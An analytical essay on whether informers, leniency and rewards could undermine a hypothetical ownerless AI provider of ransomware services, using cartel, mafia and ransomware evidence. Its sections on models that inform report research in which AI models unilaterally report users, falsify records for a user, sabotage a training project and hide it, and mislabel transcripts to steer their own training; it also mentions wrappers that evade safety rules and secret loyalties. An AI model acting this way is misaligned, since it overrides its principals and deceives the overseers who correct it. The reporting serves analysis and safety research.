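After the raid, ALPHV promised its remaining affiliates that they would manage their accounts from data centres completely isolated from each other, as Krebs on Security reported. Isolation limits what an infiltrator can reach but doesn't identify him. An AI provider that had to find its first customers among strangers would also be unable to identify infiltrators reliably, because a test of hacking skill cannot exclude a skilled informant.

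In LockBit's case, it was the operator, Khoroshev, who allegedly approached police. The indictment alleges that shortly after police seized his servers, he offered police "his services" in return for the identities of rival ransomware operators, asking them to "[g]ive me the names of my enemies". The indictment does not specify those services. Police already had his affiliates' records, so he had lost the most valuable thing he could have offered.

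### Why partners race to inform

The economist Giancarlo Spagnolo has studied leniency mainly in cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to fix prices. His survey chapter *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* argues that partners in cartels and other organised crimes lack enforceable contracts and, by working together, inevitably collect evidence against one another. Each partner is a potential witness against the others, a risk that a burglar can avoid by working alone.

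Leniency makes it harder for such a partnership to meet the kind of condition that Klein and Leffler set out for honest firms. It raises the immediate gain from betrayal, and the fear that a partner will inform makes the partnership less likely to last. Spagnolo argues that police can therefore break up a group with much smaller penalties than they would need to make its crimes unprofitable.

In *Divide et Impera*, Spagnolo (2004) distinguishes "moderate" leniency programmes, which only reduce or cancel the informer's own penalty, from "courageous" ones, which also pay him the fines collected from his partners. In his model, a well-designed courageous programme deters the crime completely. He favours giving the whole benefit to the first informer, since this creates the sharpest conflict between each member's interests and the group's.

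Predictability also seems to matter. A 1978 American programme for cartels let prosecutors decide whether to grant leniency, and few firms applied. In 1993 the Justice Department made immunity automatic for the first firm to confess before an investigation began, and applications rose more than tenfold. Ransomware affiliates who want leniency have to negotiate with a prosecutor, so their position is closer to that of firms under the 1978 programme. Spagnolo cautions, however, that a rise in convictions does not prove that a programme prevents crime, since a programme that deterred every crime would produce no convictions.

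Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011), in *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, used a laboratory experiment to test the role of fear. They paired people as competing firms that set prices over repeated rounds. Each firm earned 100 points a round under ordinary competition and 180 if both charged the best joint price. A firm that secretly undercut that price could earn 296 and leave its partner with 20. Any pair that discussed prices risked a fine if a random audit caught them or either firm reported the cartel. In most versions, the fine was 200 or 1,000 points. Under leniency, a firm that reported alone paid nothing, while its partner paid the full fine. If both reported at once, each paid half.

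Leniency strongly reduced the number of cartels. A high fine deterred people even when there was no chance of an audit, and it deterred them much more with leniency. Without audits, only a partner's report could lead to a fine, so Bigoni and colleagues conclude that most of the deterrence came from distrust between partners.

Under their rules, fear of another informer makes informing more attractive. Suppose the fine is 1,000 points and there are no audits. A player who is sure that his partner will stay silent faces no fine whether or not he reports. If he thinks there is a 20% chance that his partner will report, his average fine is 200 points if he stays silent and 100 if he reports. If he is certain that his partner will report, the fines are 1,000 and 500. The partner can make the same calculation, so each player's suspicion gives the other more reason to report.

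In a companion experiment, *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues found that people systematically reported cartels when they could earn a reward. Leniency alone prevented some cartels from forming but made the surviving ones more stable. However, the participants played for points, which are a poor substitute for the threat of prison or revenge, and each player knew exactly whom he would be informing on.

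### Informers against the mafia

Italy provides evidence from more dangerous criminals. In 1991 it introduced harsher punishments for mafia members, along with reduced sentences and protection for those who gave useful evidence. Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues (2013), in *Accomplice-Witness and Organized Crime*, model the choice facing a low-ranking member under investigation. He talks if:

(1 − a)S + L < cS + t

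S is the penalty for his crime, and a is the share of it that the state forgives. L is what he expects to lose through retaliation, c is his chance of conviction if he stays silent, and t is the personal burden of facing trial, such as fear or harm to his family.

Suppose a criminal customer faces ten years in prison, and that for him retaliation would be as bad as three more years and facing trial as bad as one. If his chance of conviction is 60%, he will talk only if the state forgives more than 60% of the penalty. If the chance is 5%, forgiving the whole penalty is not enough, and the state must also pay him.

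Leniency also has a drawback in this model: a subordinate who expects a lighter sentence will work for less, which makes the boss's business cheaper to run. The policy still reduces crime overall because the subordinate's evidence makes the boss more likely to be convicted. In a version with two subordinates, each is more willing to talk because the other might, so the state can often offer each less leniency.

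The Italian figures fit the theory. Mafia murders rose to 719 in 1991, about half the number of other intentional murders. By 2007 they had fallen to 119, about a fifth of the number of other intentional murders. Acconcia and colleagues use murders because the police learn of almost all of them. Mafia murders followed similar patterns in the four provinces that had the most, while robberies and kidnappings, which usually have nothing to do with the mafia, increased during the 1990s.

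Informers gave their evidence directly to prosecutors, who could then open cases that police had not reported. Mafia prosecutions rose to about two for every mafia crime that police reported, while the ratio for other criminal associations stayed near one.

None of this isolates the effect of leniency. Italy increased punishments at the same time, other changes in law enforcement may have helped, and the provincial data on prosecutions begin only in 1993. Many members may also have already wanted to leave when the law passed.

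The study gives better evidence about who talked. Accomplices rarely came forward before they were under investigation. Between 2000 and 2007, more informers came forward where courts acquitted fewer defendants, but the relationship was statistically reliable only in the ten districts with the worst mafia problems. Only 95 of the 833 former accomplices in the protection programme in 2008 came from the Calabrian 'Ndrangheta, which recruits among blood relatives.

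Customers of an AI provider would have much less reason to be loyal than members of a family clan. But many of them would have little fear of conviction, and a lack of such fear made Italian criminals less willing to talk.

### One informer among 194 customers

A large provider could have an informer even if almost every customer were loyal. Suppose it has 194 customers, as LockBit did, and each has an independent 1% chance of informing in a given year. The chance that at least one informs that year is 1 − 0.99^194, or about 86%. The 1% is invented, since nobody knows the real rate.

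Customers' decisions would not be independent, because the same arrests and rumours would reach many of them. Suppose each customer has a 0.5% chance of informing in nine years out of ten, but a 5.5% chance in the other year, after a wave of arrests. The average is still 1%, yet the chance of at least one informer in any year falls to about 66%. The provider would be safer in ordinary years, but in the bad year it could expect about 11 informers instead of two.

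Fear of one another, by contrast, would raise the average customer's chance of informing. If the prospect of another informer made every customer twice as likely to inform, the chance that at least one informs would rise from 86% to 98%.

But a customer has reason to fear another customer's tip only if it could lead police to him. If one tip in 20 leads police to the provider's customer records, the chance that any of the other 193 customers exposes him within the year is only about 9%. Customers would have more reason to inform first if the provider kept as much customer data as LockBit did than if it stored little and kept their accounts separate.

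### What a customer could still sell

If the State Department offered rewards for information about an ownerless provider on the terms it used for Conti, a customer could sell several kinds of information, but most kinds would earn nothing on their own.

| What the customer offers | What police could do with it | Would the Conti terms pay? |
|---|---|---|
| His own login | Observe the service from inside, as the FBI did with ALPHV | Only if it led to a person |
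| A wallet address | Trace payments and perhaps seize some of the money | Only if it led to a person |
| A server's location | Shut the server down and read its records | Only if it led to a person |
| Another customer's identity | Arrest him | Yes, up to $5 million |
| A hidden developer's identity | Arrest him and look for the service's keys | Yes, up to $10 million |

If there were no hidden developer, the rewards would mainly encourage customers to betray one another. This could still frighten some customers away, which would hurt a provider that needed their payments. But customers who dealt only with the AI would know few others to report.

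Leniency would also be much less useful against an AI provider. In Acconcia and colleagues' model, leniency reduces crime only because it puts the boss at greater risk. If the boss had nothing to lose, lighter sentences would only make crime safer for everyone else, and the best policy would be to offer no leniency. An AI provider would still have money and computing resources to lose, so leniency for its customers would make sense only if their information let police seize enough of either or catch other customers.

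Police can sometimes recover cryptocurrency. The FBI got back most of the $4.4 million ransom that Colonial Pipeline paid in 2021, Fortune reported. An informer could receive a share of what his information helped police seize, much as Spagnolo's "courageous" leniency programmes pay him from his partners' fines. But 20% of a $1 million wallet would be $200,000, far less than the State Department offers for a leader, so the government would probably have to add its own money.

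Rewards for reporting server locations would be suitable against a Level 2 provider, but a customer of a Level 3 provider might sell its locations one at a time while continuing to use the service. The AI could even sell the location of a machine it no longer needed, through someone acting for it. The government could avoid this by paying most of the reward only after the whole service had stayed offline for several months, but informers would have to wait and might never be paid.

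Paying only the first informer might also be a mistake. If several customers each knew the location of a different copy, police might need them all to talk at about the same time. Acconcia and colleagues find that the state should be more generous when two informers' evidence is worth much more together than separately. The same reasoning favours rewarding every customer who reveals a new location, even if this reduces the incentive to inform first.

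The main legal obstacle may be what a reward can be paid for, rather than its size. According to Hogan Lovells, the Secretary of State can offer up to $25 million for information that helps to reduce transnational crime. It is less clear whether that authority would cover a reward for disabling software when there was nobody to arrest.

### Customers beyond the reach of prosecutors

Many of the customers would probably live where American or British police could not arrest them. The Khoroshev indictment names five LockBit affiliates whom the United States had already charged. Three lived in Russia, one in either Russia or Ukraine, and one in Canada.

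Leniency offers little to a customer who expects never to face trial. In Acconcia and colleagues' condition, both c and t would be close to zero for him, so even full leniency would leave him worse off by his expected loss from retaliation. He would also lose the income he made with the service. He would have more reason to accept if he wanted to travel or move abroad, because he would then have more to fear from a charge.

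Money could still tempt him, especially if the government paid in cryptocurrency. But even if the AI could do little to him, his own country's authorities or other criminals might retaliate. He would also have to hand over his information before he was paid, to a government that might want to arrest him. If it refused to pay, he would be unlikely to sue, so his position would be much like that of an affiliate waiting for his share of a ransom.

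## Could an AI provider credibly promise not to inform on its customers?

The provider could also inform on its customers, and it would risk less by doing so than a human operator would, because it cannot go to prison. Its customers would want a credible commitment, meaning a promise they could believe because the AI could not break it or would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

| How the AI could expose a customer | Example | What a promise could do |
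|---|---|---|
| By its own decision | It reads a customer's plans and emails the police | Prevent it, if the promise is credible |
| In a bargain | A government pays it for its customer list | Prevent it, if the promise is credible |
| Through manipulation | Text planted in a file tricks it into revealing its instructions | Very little, because a loyal AI can still be fooled |
| Through capture | Police seize a copy along with its memory | Nothing |

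A promise would not prevent accidental leaks either. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that agents can expose sensitive information even when users make harmless requests, though most research on leaks has looked at attackers who trick an agent.

### Models that informed without being told to

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a report on the company's tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, drew wide attention to AI models that inform on users. According to a passage quoted on software developer Simon Willison's weblog, Opus 4 would "frequently take very bold action" when its users were committing serious wrongdoing, it could run commands on a computer, and its instructions included something like "take initiative". Such action included locking users out of systems or sending mass emails to journalists and police.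 Earlier models did this too, but less readily. BGR reports that Anthropic warned a model could misfire if users gave it incomplete or misleading information.

A crime service would meet most of these conditions by design. Its customers would be committing crimes, its agent would need to run commands, and an agent that works unsupervised needs some instruction to act on its own.

Other tests produced similar behaviour. Willison ran SnitchBench, in which a model read a fictional drug company's files and wrote a report saying that the company had concealed at least 12 deaths and planned to destroy the data. *Why do Generative AI Models Snitch?* (2025), a student project at Arizona State University, tested safety-trained models in 100 scenarios across 25 fields and found that they systematically informed on people or sent data out.

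*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed recent case. The researchers placed models on the laptop of Marcus, a fictional founder who was closing his company and wanted to hide from investors that he had paid himself $35,000. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sent investors the misleading figures he asked for, then found stronger evidence of fraud and passed facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure. Marcus told it to stop, but while he was away it warned investors not to rely on the figures.

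Lynch and colleagues also measured how often models did the reverse and altered company records to protect Marcus. They ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models. DeepSeek V4 altered records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 in 17 each, and GPT-5.5 in 13. Claude Opus 4.8 did so once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. The researchers caution that they had searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour, so the results are not a general ranking of the models.

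Rivasseau and Fung (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, also found more loyalty than betrayal. Most of the 16 models they tested suppressed evidence of fraud and harm to protect a company's profits, though some firmly resisted.

The same model can respond differently to the same situation. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes a test in which a model had to improve a funding email for a company in Myanmar and found that the company's main client used the company's product to monitor and target the population. Sometimes the model added a warning to investors, sometimes it refused the task, and sometimes it just improved the email.

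Developers do not want their models to inform in this way. According to Lynch and colleagues, OpenAI's published rules tell models to refuse illicit requests but not to act as law enforcers, and Anthropic's tell Claude to raise concerns or decline. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that developers could probably train models to investigate misconduct and report it when appropriate. Whether a model informs therefore depends partly on how its developer trained it.

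### Could a customer check the model?

A criminal developer would choose different training. He could retrain an open-weight model to obey customers whatever they asked. Two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, protected Marcus in most runs without this retraining. This makes a loyal AI provider plausible, but a model that alters a record for a customer could still inform on him later, and GPT-5.5 did help Marcus before it turned against him.

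The customer would still have to find out which kind of model he was dealing with, and asking it would not be enough. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models that have hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and do not admit to them when asked directly. Whoever trained the provider's model could have given it a secret loyalty too.

Testing is better than asking, but a customer would need many tests. A model that informs in 14% of cases still has about a 5% chance of never informing in 20 independent trials. Suppose a customer plans 100 jobs and will accept a 1% chance that the AI informs on him at least once. The chance per job must then be no more than about 0.01%, and he would need roughly 30,000 trials without a betrayal to be reasonably sure of that.

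The trials would also have to resemble real crimes closely enough for the model to treat them the same way. In another experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with an AI training project it objected to in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of them it hid what it had done. In 12 of the 20 runs, its output mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the researchers could not tell whether that possibility affected its behaviour. A customer would have the same difficulty, and he could mistake a hidden betrayal for a completed job.

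### Reputation and forfeited money

A customer who cannot predict the AI's behaviour might still trust it if informing would cost it enough. Let B be what the provider gains by informing, F the future profit it would lose if customers found out, D a deposit it would also lose in that case, and p the chance that they find out. Staying silent is the better choice if:

B ≤ p(F + D)

The earlier provider earns $100,000 a month and has a 99% chance of surviving each month, so its future profit is worth about $4.9 million. Suppose a government offers it $5 million for one customer's identity, the most the United States offered for information on a participant in Conti's attacks. If customers were certain to discover the betrayal and would all leave, a deposit of about $100,000 would keep the provider silent. If they had only a 10% chance of discovering it, the deposit would have to be about $45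 million, or more than 37 years of the provider's income.

The lower chance is more realistic. If the provider steals a ransom, the customer knows he has not been paid, but a customer who is arrested may never learn why. The police could have traced a payment, seized a server or talked to one of his partners, and they have good reason to protect their sources. Reputation therefore deters informing much less than it deters theft.

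The provider could put up a deposit and agree to forfeit money from it whenever a customer was arrested, whatever the cause. But if it had 200 customers and police arrested 2% of them each year for unrelated reasons, it would forfeit money about four times a year without having informed on anyone. Police could also pose as customers and stage arrests to drain the deposit.

### Contracts between criminals

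Someone also has to hold the deposit and decide when the provider has broken its promise. Juels, Kosba and Shi (2016), in *The Ring of Gyges*, examined whether smart contracts could do this for criminals who do not trust each other. Smart contracts are blockchain programs that hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. The paper argued that these contracts could replace criminals' "fragile reputation systems" and middlemen who might cheat or work for the police.

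Juels and colleagues wanted contracts that were "commission-fair": either the crime takes place and the criminal is paid, or neither happens. This is harder to achieve than a simple exchange. In their example, a contract pays for a company's stolen cryptographic key once the thief proves that it is genuine. The company could cancel the key, then hand over the worthless key and collect the reward itself. The contract would have worked as written, but the buyer would have paid his intended victim for nothing. The researchers found ways to prevent this and concluded that contracts for leaking secrets were already practical in 2016.

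A promise of silence is much harder to put into a contract, because informing would probably happen in a private conversation that left no public trace. A contract that named the customer in order to detect his arrest would also expose him, because its contents are public. Juels and colleagues assume that a blockchain will carry out a contract correctly but not keep it secret.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that AI could extend what criminal contracts can cover. A language model could read news reports and decide whether someone had committed the crime specified in the contract. The service that supplies the reports can prove which website they came from, but not that they are true. A report of an arrest would seldom reveal who had talked to the police.

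The AI judge might not be impartial either. Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which another AI had refused its instructions on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether it had followed those instructions. The correct answer was always no. When told that this answer would be used to train future models out of such refusals, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When told the reverse, it did so 3.3% of the time. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in only 11.1% of cases under the first prompt, but the researchers had built the test around values that Claude models tend to defend. Criminals who relied on an AI to settle their disputes would have to consider whether the outcome conflicted with its values. Allen and colleagues recommend that services supplying such judgments refuse requests that appear to support a crime.

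Governments might also be able to intervene. Juels and colleagues suggested designing blockchains so that an authority or a group of users could remove a criminal contract, though they left open whether cryptocurrency users would accept this. Without that power, removal is difficult. Stopping The DAO, a single contract, in 2016 took a disputed change to the entire Ethereum network, according to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026).

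### What a sealed processor can prove

A provider could instead try to make informing impossible by running inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that hides its data from the machine's owner. The processor can sign a certificate containing a digital fingerprint of the program it is running. A customer who has inspected the program can compare fingerprints and confirm that the provider is running exactly that program, without trusting the provider or its hosting company.

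Hu and Fangting explain that an agent can create its own secret keys inside such an environment, so that nobody else, including its developer, can extract them or look at the agent's internal state. This would give a criminal customer some protection against capture as well as betrayal, because police who seized the computer might find only data they could not read. Allen and colleagues caution, however, that the security of these environments comes with "important provisos". The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the environment has to stay secure against people who have physical possession of the machine.

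A customer could learn from the certificate exactly which model he was dealing with, but not whether it would report him. The certificate's fingerprint can cover a neural network's weights, but nobody can read the network's future conduct from those billions of numbers. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, contrasts smart contracts, which always produce the same result from the same starting point, with AI agents, whose output can vary even when the input is the same. An agent's failures are also hard to predict. Allen and colleagues say that these tools can help secure the systems around a model but may be unsuitable for controlling the model's own misbehaviour.

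| Question | Could the certificate answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is the provider running the program I inspected? | Yes, if the hardware is secure |
| Is it the same model that served earlier customers? | Yes, if the fingerprint covers the weights |
| Does the program delete records after each job? | Yes, if the customer can read and understand the rule |
| Will the model decide to inform? | No |
| Do the police run the service? | No |

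Confirming that the model has not changed would make its past conduct better evidence. But a Level 4 agent can change its own code and strategies, and each change would give it a new fingerprint. To keep the same fingerprint, it would have to give up some of its ability to adapt. Otherwise, customers would have to trust an altered program. Hu and Fangting expect agents without owners to drift from their original purpose as they modify themselves, replace old models and respond to their markets. Their paper is deliberately speculative, but if they are right, even an honest promise might not last.

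Keeping no records fits this technology better, because a rule that deletes records can be a short piece of ordinary code. LockBit's customers could not tell what it deleted, but a certificate could show that a deletion rule was in force. The rule would not protect a customer during the job, when the AI needs his instructions and the details of the attack. GPT-5.5 informed on Marcus while it still had access to his files. The AI would also have to send messages to the outside world to do its work, and no simple filter could recognise every message that gave a customer away. Payments on a public blockchain would remain visible whatever the AI deleted.

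The customer might also suspect that the police were running an anonymous provider, as the FBI once did with the criminal forum DarkMarket. A certificate identifies a program but not the people who wrote it or trained its model, so police could obtain one as easily as anyone else.

### What could a government offer an AI?

Some AI safety researchers have proposed making deals with misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with those of their developers. A developer might offer such a system money or another benefit for revealing its goals or doing useful work. A government could make a similar offer to an ownerless provider in return for its customers' identities, but it would be in a weaker position than a developer because it would not control the computers running the AI.

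An AI that had to pay its own costs would have a use for money, but it might also value being left alone. If the provider in the example had only a 90% chance of surviving each month, its future profit would be worth about $820,000. A government that stopped pursuing it could raise that chance to 99% and the value to $4.9 million. The government's promise to stop would therefore be worth about $4.1 million to the AI, even without any payment, provided the AI could earn as much from lawful customers after betraying its criminal ones.

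The AI would have reason to doubt a government's promise to protect it in exchange for its customers' names. It could not sue if the government broke that promise, and few governments would want to be seen protecting a system that had sold extortion services. Once the AI had handed over the names, the government would have little reason to keep protecting it.

Money would be easier to promise, but rewards often depend on an arrest or conviction, which may take years. With a 90% chance of surviving each month, the provider would have about an 8% chance of lasting two years. At the monthly discount factor of 0.99 used earlier, a $5 million reward due after two years would be worth about $310,000 to it today. To tempt an AI it was trying to shut down, a government would therefore have to pay much of the money early, before it knew whether the information was any good. Language models can invent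 convincing chats, so police would need to verify the information they had bought.

If the provider ran as several copies, a government might pay one and then find that the others were still serving criminals. Customers could also rely less on a promise of silence, because any copy that holds the customer list could sell it. The provider could require several copies to approve any payment, but one copy could still inform without being paid.

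If the provider had a hidden developer, the authorities could bargain with him more easily than with the software, because he could want leniency or protection. He might also be able to change the AI's instructions, and then customers could put little trust in the AI's own promise of silence.

### Why an offer might work even if the AI refuses

A government could announce its offer publicly without knowing how to reach the AI or whether the AI would respond. Customers would hear the offer too, and it could create distrust between them and their provider. In the laboratory experiments on cartels, the same kind of distrust between partners produced most of leniency's deterrent effect.

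Suppose a customer earns $5,000 a month more with the AI than with the next best tool, and he considers being caught as bad as losing $1 million. He should leave if he thinks the chance that the AI will inform on him is above 0.5% a month. If he previously put the chance at 0.2%, the announcement would only have to raise his estimate by slightly more than 0.3 percentage points to give him reason to leave, even if he still thought the AI would probably refuse.

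Each customer who left would also make the promise less credible to those who remained. If the example provider lost half its business, its future profit would fall from $4.9 million to about $2.5 million. Even if customers were certain to discover a betrayal, the provider would then need a deposit of about $2.5 million, up from about $100,000, for its potential losses to outweigh a $5 million reward. With less income, it would find that sum harder to raise, so more customers might leave.

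A large reward could also cause more crime. If one customer's identity were worth $5 million, an AI might recruit criminals just to sell their identities, and it might first help them commit crimes to make those identities more valuable. Fear of this would drive some customers away, but a government could end up paying for crimes that would not otherwise have happened. Paying only for customers who joined before the reward was announced would reduce that danger, though it would also reassure new customers.

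The offer would do little to frighten customers the police cannot reach, so it would mainly drive away those they could arrest, including company insiders with access that an AI provider could not easily get for itself.

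## Would customers copy or seize the service instead of paying for it?

A customer who doubted that the provider would stay silent might try to copy the AI's software and run it on his own computers, or seize the whole service along with its money. Either way, he would stop paying and have more control over what the AI could reveal. Criminals have obtained several ransomware programs without their owners' consent, and they found it easier to get the software than to replace the business around it.

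### When ransomware code escaped its owners

The Babuk ransomware group was less than a year old when its source code appeared online in September 2021. SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware* attributes the leak to one of the group's operators, and the security firm SentinelOne's *Hypervisor Ransomware* to a developer. The leak included a program for attacking VMware ESXi, which lets one physical server run many virtual ones.

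SentinelOne traced 10 ransomware families to that program. They appeared between mid-2022 and mid-2023, so criminals took some time to use the code. The link to one group, REvil, is tentative because REvil was already using its own program three months before the leak. SentinelOne suggests the groups may have hired the same developer.

SentinelOne says the leak "crippled" Babuk's longevity, and SecurityWeek reports that it let researchers release a free decryption tool about two months later. Victims who can restore their files for free have less reason to pay, so affiliates might have left Babuk even if they had no use for the leaked code.

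Conti seems to have copied Babuk's code. Its leaked chats show that in early 2021 it could not get its own ESXi program to work. A Conti ESXi version appeared in April 2022, and SentinelOne found strong similarities to Babuk's code. By then, a leaker angry at Conti's support for Russia had published Conti's chats and source code, so other criminals could copy Conti too. Conti closed within months of the leak, but it had other problems, so it is unclear how many affiliates left because they could use the code for free.

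In September 2022, someone leaked the builder for LockBit 3.0, a version first detected that June. According to the security firm Cynet, the leaker claimed his team had hacked LockBit's servers, but the group blamed an unhappy former programmer. Trend Micro's *LockBit Attempts to Stay Afloat With a New Version* also attributes the leak to a developer associated with the group.

The security firm Kaspersky examined 396 samples of LockBit ransomware in Securelist's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs*. Most came from the leaked builder. In 77 samples the ransom note never mentioned LockBit, which suggests that other criminals had made them. Many samples kept most of the builder's default settings, which Kaspersky took as a sign of urgency or laziness. Security Affairs' *Leaked LockBit 3.0 ransomware builder used by multiple threat actors* names Bl00dy and Buhti among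 the groups that used the builder.

Some affiliates may have left LockBit to use its leaked builder for free, but LockBit was still the largest ransomware service of 2023. It lost its lead only after police seized its records, 17 months after the leak.

Lawful software can survive piracy too, but its owner can ask a court to help stop it, which an ownerless AI serving criminals could not do. Companies use a commercial product called Cobalt Strike to test their security by imitating an attacker, and criminals have used cracked copies for years. In 2023 Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, and Microsoft obtained an American court order to disrupt servers running those copies.

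### What the copies lacked

Leaked software soon falls behind the original. The security firm Calif found that ransomware made with the leaked LockBit builder had an encryption mistake that might let victims recover some data without paying, and a design flaw that could permanently destroy files. Newer versions no longer had the encryption mistake, so people still using the free builder had a worse product.

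They also had to manage without the rest of LockBit's service. In an attack that Kaspersky investigated, a group calling itself National Hazard Agency used the builder but told its victim to contact it through Tox or email, whereas LockBit's affiliates had a dedicated negotiation site. Such a group would also have to publish stolen data and launder the ransom without LockBit's help.

*Beyond the Hype*, by the London think tank RUSI, argues that most innovation in ransomware came from how criminals organised themselves, not from new technology. One example is distinct brands, which make a group notorious and help victims trust it in negotiations. A victim might have heard that LockBit's decryption tools worked, but would know nothing about National Hazard Agency.

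A rival can also learn from software without stealing it. Developers at The Gentlemen take apart samples of Babuk, Qilin, LockBit 5.0 and Medusa and adopt the strongest techniques, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Groups Increasingly Deploy EDR Kill Techniques* (2026). Qilin, whose samples they study, still claimed the most attacks in the second quarter of 2026.

New groups, whether or not they use copied code, have mostly added to the market. Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026) reports that the security firm Black Kite counted 61 new groups in the year to March 2026. They added victims without displacing established operators, and the five largest groups accounted for 43.6% of victims.

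Sinobi is a partial exception. It emerged in July 2025, probably as an offshoot of Lynx, and was the third most prolific group on leak sites by the end of that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Victim Numbers Rise, Despite Drop in Active Extortion Groups*. Lynx remained active but accounted for only a small share of incidents. However, an offshoot may take experienced people as well as code, while a customer who copied an AI's software could take only the code.

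### Taking over a rival's service

A thief who seized a running service could gain its customers, money and name as well as its software. In September 2026, the hacking group ShinyHunters claimed to have taken over the website and infrastructure of Clop, a rival extortion group, apparently in response to a threat from Clop (Kobie, 2026, *Cyber criminal groups suffer from the same security weaknesses they routinely exploit*). Experts warned that the takeover could endanger Clop's earlier victims if their data leaked.

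More evidence comes from a fight in April 2026, which *Ransomware Turf War as 0APT and KryBit Groups Trade Blows* (Muncaster, 2026) describes using research by the anti-ransomware firm Halcyon. A group called 0APT published data from the panel of KryBit, a newcomer with two administrators and five affiliates. KryBit hacked back, defaced 0APT's leak site and released its source code and access logs. The logs showed that 0APT had invented the more than 190 victims it listed in January and was running its site from an Android phone's memory card.

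0APT could not recover, but it had already failed to attract affiliates, so KryBit had little to take over. KryBit used its access to humiliate its rival.

Even a successful service would lose value if customers heard that someone had seized it, because they would assume that the new owner had their records. LockBit's affiliates had to make the same assumption after the police operation. A thief who wanted to keep the customers would have to impersonate the old provider. This might be easier with an AI provider, since its customers would never have met anyone from the service.

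### Criminals already steal from AI services

In a June 2026 talk, Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official who now leads ransomware research at Halcyon, said, "Criminal AI markets have a theft problem," according to CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026). In her example, rivals stole login details from a service using the name WormGPT and published them on the forum where the service had sold access. Computer Weekly's *The ‘year of AI’* (2026) reports from the same talk that people who run dark-web services are more vulnerable to one another than to the police, and that customers risk having their details exposed.

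Customers also want tools without paying for them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* reports that Kaiser described a program that defeats identity checks and was so well known that criminals were apparently looking for pirated copies.

In another alleged theft, from February 2026, someone published a WormGPT customer database. Zimmermann's *Alleged WormGPT breach exposes 19,000 user records, researchers say* reports that the data covers about 19,000 users and includes email addresses and subscription details. The operators have not confirmed the breach, though a sample looked consistent with real records.

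A thief who broke into one of these services would probably not find a valuable model. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that current WormGPT products share no code with the 2023 original. Many are wrappers that resell access to another developer's model, such as Grok or Mixtral, with instructions meant to get around its safety rules. Copying a wrapper would give the thief those instructions and perhaps a key to someone else's account.

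Sellers have copied the WormGPT name far more than its software. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* says "countless" operations have used the name since the original appeared. According to CSO Online, some take payment and provide nothing, so buyers can now infer very little from the name. Imitators could damage an AI provider's reputation in the same way without breaking into its computers.

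A lawful reseller may have suffered a similar theft. In February 2025, a hacker claimed to have breached OmniGPT, which gave its users access to several companies' models. SiliconANGLE's *AI aggregator OmniGPT reportedly breached, leaking sensitive user data online* (2025) reports that he published more than 34 million lines of conversations, along with users' email addresses and phone numbers. If the claim is true, he took customers' private data but none of the models.

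### What a thief could take from an AI provider

An AI provider that ran its own model would have more to steal than a wrapper does, but some parts would be more useful than others.

| Part | When a thief could use it | What would happen to its value |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Once he had suitable hardware | Falls as better models appear |
| Software and instructions around the model | At once, if he had a model to run with them | Falls without updates |
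| Memory of earlier jobs | At once | Lessons become outdated, but customers' secrets may stay valuable |
| Accounts and access keys | At once | Lost when the account's owner or the company behind it cancels them |
| Money | At once, with the wallet's key | Goes to whoever moves it first |
| The key that proves the provider's name | At once | Falls when customers learn that someone has copied it |

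The hardware a thief would need depends on the size of the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would occupy a terabyte and take about 22 hours to copy at 100 megabits per second. Holding its weights in fast memory would require at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes each. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, would occupy only 15 gigabytes and could run on one good graphics card. The thief could rent processors for the larger model, but he would then depend on a hosting company, as the provider had.

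The weights might not be secret. In a review of criminal forums, ReliaQuest found that most attackers prefer to exploit existing models because building their own is slower, more expensive and less reliable. If the provider used an open-weight model, a thief could download most of what he wanted, and breaking in would get him only what the provider had added through further training.

The memory could then be the most useful part, because it would contain what the agent had learned from earlier jobs. It would also contain evidence of other people's crimes, which a thief could use to blackmail the provider's other customers. But if police searched the thief's computer, they might suspect him of those crimes.

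A wallet differs from software because two people cannot both spend the same money. A customer who obtained its key could empty it within minutes. If the provider had no other funds, it would then miss its next hosting payment and shut down. A thief who wanted to keep using the service would therefore have to pay its bills.

A thief who stole the provider's signing key could pose as the provider and collect advance payments. Once the provider noticed, each could sign messages calling the other an impostor, and customers could not tell from the signatures which was genuine. The stolen identity would therefore be more useful for a quick fraud than for a lasting business.

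### Why a fearful customer might still want a copy

A customer might prefer a private copy that was worse and more expensive than the service if it made him less likely to be caught. Suppose the copy costs him $2,000 a month more to run than he pays for the service and, without updates, earns him $1,000 a month less, leaving him $3,000 a month worse off. If he considers being caught as bad as losing $1 million, he should still prefer the copy as long as it lowers his monthly chance of being caught by more than 0.3 percentage points.

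A former customer with his own copy of the service could erase its memory after each job and block it from contacting anyone except his targets. He could restore the same version every time so that its behaviour could not gradually change. Police who seized the original provider would learn nothing about the jobs he did with the copy, though the provider might still have records from when he was a customer.

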